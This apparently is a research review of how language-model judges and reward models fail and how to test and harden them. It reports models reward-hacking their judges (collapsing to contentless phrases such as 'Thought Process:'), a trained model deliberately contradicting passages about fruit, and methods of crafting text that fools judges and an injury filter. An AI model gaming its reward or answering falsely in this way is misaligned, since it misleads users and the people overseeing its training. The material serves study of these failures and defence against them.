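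The test has only 20 claims for each of these patterns, so a judge that gets 10 right could have a true accuracy from about 30% to 70%. Some labels are also debatable, since the public can doubt something that is true. People who checked a sample of the automatic labels agreed with 23 of 24 for claims whose meaning had stayed the same, but only 13 of 33 for reversed claims. Dhole and colleagues therefore corrected the test claims by hand.

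After training on standard labelled claims, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on "barely" and similar words fell from 70% to 55%. When altered claims were added to the training data, its accuracy reached 80%.

### The wording of the question

Rewording a question can change a model's verdict even when the facts stay the same. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested this on 138 insurance scenarios. In one, an accident damages the GPS system in a man's car. His policy covers accessories, and the question is whether ordinary English speakers would call the GPS system an "accessory". The researchers asked 15 models about each scenario in nine ways. For example, they reversed the order of "yes or no", added "not", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policy covered the loss.

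The models reached the same verdict with all nine questions in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of 138 scenarios and 15 models. For example, asking whether the model agreed that the man was not covered, instead of whether it agreed that he was, changed the share of "covered" verdicts by 64 percentage points for the base version of Llama 70B and by 46 points for the instruction-tuned version.

Much of this inconsistency may come from models whose answers depend little on the question. If a model always answers "yes", its answer means that the policy covers a loss when the question is "Is he covered?" and that it does not when the question is "Is he not covered?" With the plain yes-or-no question, six of the models gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 scenarios. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, but it gave the same verdict on at least eight of the nine questions in only 68 scenarios.

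GPT-4 also came closest to human judgement, again with the plain question. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people considered the loss covered. With the best threshold, they predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". None of the 15 models was a reasoning model, so current judges may do much better. Where the inconsistency remains, a lawyer could try different questions until one produces the desired answer, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

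### Where the effects come from

Models may give higher scores to text with specialist vocabulary and citations partly because of pretraining. Writers who know a subject tend to use both, so a model can learn to associate them with reliable text before anyone trains it to judge.

Another is the people who supply the labels. In the *illusory truth effect*, people judge a statement to be truer because they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the 1977 experiment that first showed this. Students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart, and gave higher ratings to repeated statements, whether true or false. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found an effect of half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would outscore a comparable new one about 64%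 of the time.

The usual explanation is that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. *Is the Plausibility Account of the Illusion of Truth Effect Plausible?* (Chang, 2019) reviews studies in which larger type, rhyme or a confident speaker also made statements seem truer. But Chang's own experiments suggest that content matters too. Participants gave a statement lower ratings after reading similar sentences that contradicted it, even though the words had become familiar. In a second experiment, the plausibility of a statement's least plausible part predicted the ratings better than reaction times did.

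The third source is labels in which style and quality are correlated, as in the example of content and style weights in the section on human labels. This can happen even if every label is correct. More careful raters would reduce the illusory truth effect, but they would not remove this correlation, because the better answers really are better written.

Comparing judges and people on the same pairs helps to separate these explanations. If reward models had only learned their raters' preferences, they should favor a feature about as much as people do. Across Bharadwaj and colleagues' five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the option with more of the feature (average correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

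The training labels may explain this. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always choosing the longer response matches about 57% of human choices in two large collections, and reports that training can greatly amplify such a slight tendency.

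Changing the labels is a more direct test. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the losing response had an added feature such as jargon. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 for structure and flattery. Labels can therefore weaken some of these preferences, but this does not prove that labels created them, since new labels could also override a preference learned in pretraining.

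Lukassen and colleagues' study tested two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B and also used Qwen itself as a language-model judge. A claimed majority changed 6 in 100 of Qwen's verdicts beyond chance, but 26 and 27 in 100 of the decision models' verdicts. All three share the same pretraining, so pretraining cannot explain the difference. It might come from the decision models' further training, or from their answering without first writing an explanation.

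Other results point to pretraining, because the invented professor in the section on coherence affected methods that used no human labels for the task, and the altered sentences in the section on probability received misleading scores from methods that used no labels at all.

The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer, appears in some models but not others, so models do not simply inherit it from human writing. Bouleimen and colleagues showed four models a series of social media feeds in which one statement kept reappearing, then asked for ratings. Repetition raised Gemma 3 4B's truth ratings in particular. It raised Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment, which suggests a general effect of familiarity. Llama 3.1 8B fitted neither pattern, and repetition did not affect GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. The study tested repetition only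 within a conversation, so falsehoods repeated often in training text could still gain credibility during pretraining.

There is fairly strong evidence that labels play a role in reward models. Nobody outside the companies that make commercial judges can separate the role of labels from other sources, because the training data is not public.

### When better style deserves a better score

Rewarding style is not always an error. Soumik also tested 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was missing about 60% of its text. The judges chose the complete answer 88–100% of the time. They were right to prefer the longer answer, because the extra text contained information.

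Whether style should count also depends on what the judge measures. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models strongly favored structured answers, but so did people, and their choices differed on only about 15% of pairs. A judge of helpfulness should probably reward a list that readers find easier to use, but a judge of plausibility should not, because formatting a claim as a bullet point doesn't make it more reasonable.

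Some changes that look stylistic alter the claim itself. "The drug probably works" asserts less than "The drug works", so it is more plausible when the evidence is incomplete. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick gave higher probabilities to statements with expressions like "almost certain" than to those with "unlikely", so a model's scores can reflect such differences. Penalising every hedge would discourage accurate statements of uncertainty. Vague claims also assert less. "Exercise supports health" is easier to believe than a claim about exactly how exercise lowers inflammation, so it should get a higher plausibility score, even though the specific claim may be much more useful.

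A real citation also adds content, because it gives the reader something to check. Lukassen and colleagues used invented citations, some of them implausible, so the judges may have been right to discount them. Only a test with real citations could show whether the judges discount citations too much.

Style that adds no content can still be a useful clue if it usually accompanies quality in the texts being judged. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges that compare answers about pictures. In the original test, always choosing the more informative answer would have been right 68% of the time, and the judges scored over 65%. When the researchers changed the mix so that the more informative answer was right only half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that relies on such a clue can therefore do well on ordinary text but fail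 once writers learn to produce the clue without the quality.

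## What changes when the judge grades or rewards AI outputs?

When a judge only grades answers, its mistakes make the grades less accurate but don't change the answers. When people use its scores to choose answers or train a model, the mistakes also affect what readers get, and an error that was rare at the start can end up in nearly every answer. The harm depends more on whether the model writing the answers can learn to produce what the judge wrongly accepts than on how often the judge is wrong.

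### Grading explanations that nobody can verify

Some AI outputs have no known right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that puts a model's hidden states into words. One part of the autoencoder turns the numbers of a hidden state into a short description, and another part tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the recovery more accurate. The measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance explained:

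$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is the reconstruction, and $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average hidden state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The formula doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. To get readable descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries that Claude had written of the text behind each hidden state.

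In 2026, another group trained autoencoders of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B and used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the descriptions. The judge read 1,000 texts with their descriptions, split each description into claims, and scored each claim from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A claim counted as "plausible" if it was true of the text, so the task was closer to checking a claim against evidence than to judging common sense. One autoencoder started from Claude's honest guesses about what Qwen was representing, and another from guesses Claude had deliberately made false.

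| Starting descriptions | FVE before and after reward training | Plausible claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| Deliberately false guesses | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

When training started from honest guesses, reconstruction improved but the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds. The autoencoder that started from falsehoods reconstructed hidden states almost as well, even though over 99% of its claims were still implausible. One possible reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and reconstruction may need little else. An autoencoder trained on only the last paragraph of each description still scored 0.67 on reconstruction.

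The score is limited evidence about the hidden states, because the judge never saw them and nobody knows what a true explanation of them would be. If a description calls a blog post about exercise a book, it is probably wrong about the model too, although the model could have misread the post. A true claim about the text is weaker evidence that the description is right about the model, because Claude can summarise a text accurately without access to the hidden state. The score is therefore better at ruling descriptions out than at confirming them. The fall from 21% to 7.6% is more informative than either figure alone, since a judge that was too strict throughout would have lowered both.

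The share of false claims may not fall in larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat during training on Claude models, while the quality of the writing declined. Their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes misclassified claims. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, so the researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

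The researchers also tested the descriptions without using a judge. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its hidden state mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. Unlike a plausibility score, this result is evidence that the description captured something the model was using.

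### When the writer and the judge are related

In the Qwen experiment, Claude wrote the starting descriptions and also scored the results. If the judge favoured Claude's phrasing, the early scores would be too high and the drop in scores would look larger than it was. That preference cannot have been very strong, because Claude's deliberately false descriptions led to scores near zero.

Shared errors are a more serious problem than shared style. Two models that learned from much of the same text may have picked up the same misconceptions, which would make the judge least useful on the mistakes the writing model is most likely to make. If the writing model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong, a judge that catches 90% of those errors misses 20. A judge that shares many of the writing model's misconceptions and catches only 40% misses 120. That same judge could still catch 90% of errors in a test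 that used wrong answers from another source.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, describes a judge that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers when the writer was weak but only 17% when the writer was strong. A strong writer's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so shared training is not necessarily the cause. Either way, a false positive rate measured on one writer may not apply to another.

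Adding more judges helps less than the number suggests. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine leading models, used together as judges, were worth about two independent votes. A simple formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, $\rho$ must be about 0.44. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.3.

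### What a model writes and what it approves

A developer can also ask a model to judge its own answers. This can be useful because models often reject what they wrote. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7+8 is, and "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* to introduce the mismatch between a model's answers and its judgments of them.

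A judge that approves everything would always agree with the writer, so for some tasks Li and colleagues asked the writer for a deliberately wrong answer half the time, which the judge had to reject. For others, they showed the judge the model's answer and an alternative in random order and asked which was better. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its consistency was 95% on trivia but only 62% on an arithmetic puzzle.

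A yes-or-no measure misses answers that the model approves but rarely writes. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead compared scores across all the candidate answers. Gemma-2-2B's most likely completion of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", yet the model answered "No" when asked whether olives are fruits. It agreed that poodles are mammals but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

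The poodle example is not really a contradiction, since "dog" is a more natural way to finish the sentence. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, developed a correction for this. Suppose a model is unsure which answers are right. The probability that it writes an answer $y$ is the probability it gives to $y$ being right, $p_V(y)$, times how often it would choose $y$ in that case. When someone asks for a wrong answer instead, the probability of writing $y$ is $1 - p_V(y)$ times how often it would choose $y$ if $y$ were wrong. If those two choice rates are equal, they cancel when we divide:

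$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p(y \mid \text{asked for a right answer})}{p(y \mid \text{asked for a wrong answer})}$$

For example, when asked for a noble gas, a model might write "helium" with probability 0.3 and "oganesson" with probability 0.002. If these probabilities fall to 0.003 and 0.00002 when it is asked for a wrong answer, both ratios are 100, which corresponds to a 99% chance of being right. The rare answer is then as acceptable as the common one. The correction is only approximate, because the choice rates may differ in practice and models get little training in giving wrong answers on request.

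Both papers also train models to close the gap, but in opposite directions. *RankAlign* mainly trains the judge to rank answers as the writer does. This raised the correlation between the judge's and writer's scores from 0.76 to 0.94 on a test of word categories. But on trivia, the share of the model's 100 most likely answers that were correct fell from 88.6% to 44.5%. Training the judge to agree with the writer also makes it less useful for catching the writer's mistakes.

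The 2026 method trains the writer to follow the judge on tasks where the judge is more accurate. The writer's probabilities then separated right answers from wrong ones better than with the best earlier method, by up to 7.3 percentage points, and the judge did not get worse. In effect, the judge is rewarding the writer, so the writer can also learn the judge's mistakes.

### Choosing the answer with the best score

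The simplest way to use a judge's scores is to have a model write many answers and keep the one that scores highest. To see what this does, suppose each score is the sum of real quality and a bonus for style:

$$S = Q + B$$

Let $Q$ and $B$ be independent and follow bell curves with an average of 0. We measure quality in units of its own standard deviation, and the bonus has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in those units. An answer with a score of $s$ then has an expected quality of $s/(1+\sigma^2)$. The highest of $n$ scores averages $m_n\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. Combining the two gives

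$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid \text{highest score}] = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}$$

For 100 answers, $m_n$ is about 2.51.

| Spread of the style bonus ($\sigma$) | Expected quality of the chosen answer | Expected style bonus of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect judge) | 2.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 7.14 |

When style and quality have equal spreads, the developer gets about 70% of the benefit of a perfect judge. When style's spread is three times as large ($\sigma = 3$), the chosen answer is only 0.79 standard deviations better than average, and style accounts for 90% of its winning score. Generating more answers helps little, since the judge's choice from a million would have an expected quality about 1.54 standard deviations above average, which a perfect judge would achieve with ten.

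In this model, more choice always helps at least a little. That changes if style comes at the expense of quality, for instance because a smoother answer leaves out an awkward but necessary qualification. If $Q$ and $B$ have correlation $\rho$, the expected quality becomes

$$m_n\,\frac{1 + \rho\sigma}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2 + 2\rho\sigma}}$$

With $\sigma = 3$ and $\rho = -0.5$, the best-scoring of 100 answers is 0.47 standard deviations lower in quality than average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 is 0.61 lower. This rise in score as quality falls is called over-optimisation. A developer who looks only at the scores will think the answers are improving.

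Even if style never affects a plausibility judge, choosing the answer it rates most plausible favours answers that say very little, because vague claims are easier to believe. The judge's ratings would be correct, but the developer would be using them for the wrong purpose.

### From choosing to training

Choosing can only pick from what the model already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. In a common method that Gupta and Joshi describe, the model writes a group of answers to the same question, the judge gives each a reward $r_i$, and training compares each reward with the rest of the group:

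$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers and the judge accepts one of them because of its opening phrase. The accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to open with that phrase. If this happens on many questions, the phrase can spread to almost every answer. Once the judge accepts all four answers to a question, every advantage is zero and the model stops learning from that question.

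### The run that ended in "Thought Process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered a severe case by accident (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) while training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, the model's response and the correct answer, and gave a reward of 1 if the response matched the correct answer and 0 otherwise. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

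Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. For 94.26% of them, its entire response was "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were phrases like "Let's solve this problem step by step." None of these responses contained an answer. The judge marked about 90% of them correct, even though it had the correct answers to compare them with.

To find out how common the problem was, Zhao and colleagues gave 12 judges ten responses to questions from five benchmarks. None of the responses contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. They were a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, two opening phrases, and the word "Solution" in four languages.

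| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest for any response and benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
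| Master-RM 32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

A low average acceptance rate can hide a serious weakness. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 87% of the questions from a mathematics competition but almost never accepted the word "Solution". This matters because a model being trained needs only one response that works. Acceptance rates also varied by subject in ways that are hard to predict. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 28.2% on the competition questions and 0.7% on a general set, while o1 averaged 0.4% on the competition questions and 17.6% on school maths.

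Larger judges did not always have lower false positive rates. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters combined fairly low rates with good general accuracy, but the rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of with the response. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on school maths from 87.6% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, the rate only fell from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

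### A repair with 20,000 bad examples

Zhao and colleagues trained the repaired judges on examples of the mistake. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical one states that to solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median and average. The researchers labelled all these sentences as incorrect, added them to the original set, and used the result to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data, so the judges had not simply memorised them.

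Multi-sub RM started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and learned from the original 160,000 graded responses without the 20,000 added bad ones. Training on the original responses cut the average false positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding the bad ones was associated with a further drop to 0.1%. Their benefit was clearer in the worst case, where the rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

A judge could avoid false positives by rejecting nearly everything, so Zhao and colleagues also compared its verdicts with those of people. Five of the researchers graded 500 ordinary responses and took a majority vote. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

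$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of verdicts that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. The smaller repaired judge scored 0.90, the same as GPT-4o, and the larger one scored 0.87. Multi-sub RM scored 0.91, so the extra examples did not noticeably harm ordinary grading.

The same test gave Qwen2.5-72B a kappa of 0.88, although that judge had accepted about two-thirds of the contentless responses and ruined a training run. The test's 500 responses were all real attempts at answering, so none was a lone colon. A judge can agree closely with people on ordinary text and still fail badly on text that only a model in training would produce.

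The general-purpose judges in this test, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are all out of date now, so these rates may not apply to current models. But the underlying problem has reappeared in later work. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems with a different judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a single successful run would not have shown that the judge was safe. They also searched each judge's own likely outputs for phrases that would fool it, which raised the false positive rate above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. They call this an upper bound because more realistic additions to a response worked less often.

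Zhao and colleagues tested their repaired judge only on fixed responses and never trained a model to write responses against it. The judge was almost never fooled by ten known phrases, but a model that can try millions of others might still find some that fool it.

### Teaching a model to give false answers

A judge that is wrong about facts can do damage that is harder to notice than a rewarded colon, because the answers it rewards still look like answers. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with questions about short passages of text. They trained two judges based on Llama 2 7B, one on correct labels and the other on the same data with every label reversed for questions about fruit. The second judge was therefore reliable except on fruit.

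They then trained several models to answer questions, either by rewarding answers according to the faulty judge's score or by having the models imitate answers it accepted. When a quarter to three-quarters of the training questions were about fruit, the larger models learned to answer falsely about fruit and truthfully about other things. Smaller models needed more of the faulty examples to learn this. When all the questions were about fruit, false answers spread to every subject. GPT-3.5 Turbo was then truthful only 13% of the time, according to the judge with correct labels.

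Poorer reading alone does not explain the models' false answers. Given a passage stating that apples have low potassium, the trained GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that they are known for high potassium. When the passage stated that they have high potassium, it answered that they are not a good source. The model must have used the content of both passages to contradict them. Hofstätter and colleagues call this lying, though their evidence is a set of examples, not a measured rate. The same model replied "Yes, apples are definitely square" when asked if it was sure. Putting two truthful examples on other subjects in the prompt doubled its truthfulness to 27%, so some of its earlier behaviour was still available.

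These models are old, and the researchers planted the error. The experiment shows that a model can learn a judge's factual mistakes, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

### Why the error rate does not predict the damage

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted several kinds of error in a checker's verdicts to see which do the most harm. They used sums with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can check them exactly. They then trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, using the program's verdicts, which they made wrong in chosen ways. With a correct checker, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to around 90%.

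| The checker's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Gives a moderate share of random wrong verdicts | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
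| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses to almost zero |

Random errors do less harm because the writer cannot learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi explain that they mostly weaken the training signal, by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

A judge that randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones preserves 70% of the average reward gap between right and wrong answers. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly, so it may finish at a lower accuracy on a fixed training budget.

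Wrongly rejecting good answers is also less dangerous if the writer can find another way to give them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic.

The difference between "Certainly" and "python" comes from what each word brings with it. A model that starts with "Certainly!" can still do the sum properly afterwards. A model rewarded for "python" began writing imitation computer code, followed by a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call a phrase's conditional advantage:

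$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^*(y) \mid y \text{ contains } t\right]$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that a correct checker would give the answer $y$, and the average covers every answer containing the phrase $t$. If $C(t)$ is positive, answers with the phrase tend to be better than average, and rewarding it usually just stops progress early. If $C(t)$ is negative and the phrase is already fairly common, rewarding it tends to cause a collapse. Rare phrases with negative $C(t)$ usually disappeared during training.

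The initial false positive rate was a poor predictor of the final result. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side. In another, it accepted them on only one side, which halved the range of accepted errors and lowered the initial false positive rate. The final result was worse in the second test, probably because the one-sided reward pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

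Using a correct checker for one training step in ten was enough to restore progress where accuracy had stopped improving, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Evidence from ordinary judges

Planted keywords are simpler than the weaknesses of a real judge, but studies of more realistic rewards have found similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model using rewards from a judge that scored individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. Rephrasing is meant to preserve the reasoning, so much of what the model had learned was apparently how to word its responses for that judge.

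Not every bias has this effect. In another experiment in the survey, researchers gave judges eight biases and trained models against those judges. The models learned to exploit six of the biases, taking between 68 and 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases that had less to do with the task took longer to find. Training could therefore teach a model to exploit a wording effect like those in the previous section, but testing a judge on fixed text cannot show whether the model will learn to do so.

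A more accurate judge can improve the trained model, but the gain may be small. In one surveyed study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another study, a checker that was far more accurate on a fixed test raised the trained model's results by only 0.8 points. Most of this research concerns mathematics or code, where the judge can often refer to a correct answer. A plausibility judge usually has no such answer, so there is little reason to expect it to be harder to exploit.

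Replacing the judge with a stronger one can also hide the problem. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison between judges that answer immediately and judges that reason in writing first. Models trained against the immediate judges learned to exploit them, whatever the judges' size. Models trained against the reasoning judges scored well even with the stronger "gold" judge that the researchers used to measure real quality, but they had learned to write text that fooled that judge too. One reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark, so anyone relying on that benchmark alone would have considered the training a success.

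## How can a judge be tested and made harder to fool?

A judge needs several kinds of test, because a judge that agrees with people on ordinary text can still accept nonsense from a model trained using its scores. The best-supported remedy is to find texts that fool the judge and retrain it on them. Fooling the judge then takes more time and effort, but it is still possible.

### Five tests

| Test | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
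|---|---|---|
| Human labels kept out of training | How often the judge is right about ordinary text | How it handles unusual text |
| Same content in different wording | Whether wording changes the score | Whether the judge notices content at all |
| Similar wording with opposite content | Whether content changes the score | Whether enough polish could outweigh it |
| Text with no content | Whether the judge accepts empty phrases | Whether it accepts real answers that are wrong |
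| A fresh sample of text the judge has rewarded | What a model has already learned to exploit | What it will learn with more training |

A judge that does well on held-out labels may still fail on other text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unusual inputs. The judge Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with people on ordinary answers but ruined a training run by rewarding "Thought Process:".

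Changing the wording or format of a test can reveal shortcuts that a judge's score on the original test doesn't show. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered a standard test for reward models in 28 ways that should not change which of two responses is better. In the maths questions, every correct solution originally had its answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy in one case from over 95% to 73%. Some alterations, such as putting a response in quotation marks, make the response slightly worse and could justify a lower score, so *reWordBench* altered both responses and checked whether the judge still preferred the same one.

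Combining changes of wording and content shows which has more influence. Suppose a judge reads that the museum is closed on Mondays and gives these logits to four sentences about Anna's visit:

| Day of the visit | Plain wording | With "naturally" added |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Monday | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Changing the day shifts the logit by 1.5, and the extra word adds 0.6, so the plain Tuesday sentence still scores higher than the embellished Monday one. But if each further embellishment also added 0.6, three of them would raise the Monday sentence to 2.3 and reverse the order.

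The easiest way to test a judge is to give it text with no content, because every acceptance is an error and nobody has to label anything. But a test that used only blank or very short responses would not show whether the judge catches nonsense inside a real answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model with 70 billion parameters could give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

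For the fresh sample, people label a random selection of answers that the judge scored highly, without seeing the scores. They repeat this throughout training because the model's answers change. If the judge's scores rise but the human verdicts don't improve, the model is probably exploiting the judge.

### How much a small test can show

If a judge is right on a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen examples, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

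$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 75% on 50 labels has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 87%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so it is about 6 points with 200 labels and 3 with 800. Detecting a change in accuracy is harder because both measurements are uncertain. At this level of accuracy, two separate samples of 50 have to differ by about 17 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

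Testing two judges on the same examples is more efficient, because only the examples on which one is right and the other wrong can show which is more accurate. Suppose a new judge and an old one differ in this way on 10 of 50 examples, and the new one is right on seven of those 10. Its accuracy is 8 percentage points higher, but two equally accurate judges would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

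A perfect result can also mislead. After training, the conceptual-reasoning judge gave none of the 58 bad model-written critiques in one test set a score of 0.9 or more. If it actually made this mistake 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 58 cases would be

$$0.95^{58} \approx 0.05$$

The test therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a test has no failures in $n$ cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases.

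These calculations apply only to new cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and a model in training does not draw its answers at random. If a judge wrongly accepts one phrasing in a million, a random test of 3,000 cases will almost certainly miss it, but a model that tries millions of phrasings may find it and then use it every time.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes an early attempt to make a language-model judge extremely reliable. The judge was a classifier that filtered the output of a model that continued stories. It read three sentences of a story and a possible fourth, then estimated the probability that the fourth introduced a physical injury. If the probability was above a threshold, the filter discarded the sentence and the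 story model tried again. An injury that gets through this filter is like a bad statement that a plausibility judge accepts, although the task itself was not about plausibility.

The classifier was a pretrained model with 304 million parameters, fine-tuned on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. Ziegler and colleagues then collected adversarial examples in three rounds, retraining the classifier as they went:

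1. Contractors wrote snippets that they believed contained an injury but that the classifier scored below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased the handwritten snippets, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier failed to flag.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much they lowered the score. This produced 4,904 examples.

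When people later relabelled everything, they found an injury in 46% of the handwritten examples but only 21% of the paraphrases. Keeping only the examples that the classifier accepted had favoured paraphrases that lost the injury, so anyone who uses automatic rewrites should check that they keep the original content.

For each adversarial example they added, the researchers removed one original snippet, so a larger training set cannot explain the results:

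| Measure | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a successful attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Time to find one without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Attacks took about twice as long after the training, but the error rate on ordinary text did not measurably change. The test was too small to detect even a large improvement, because 2 misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

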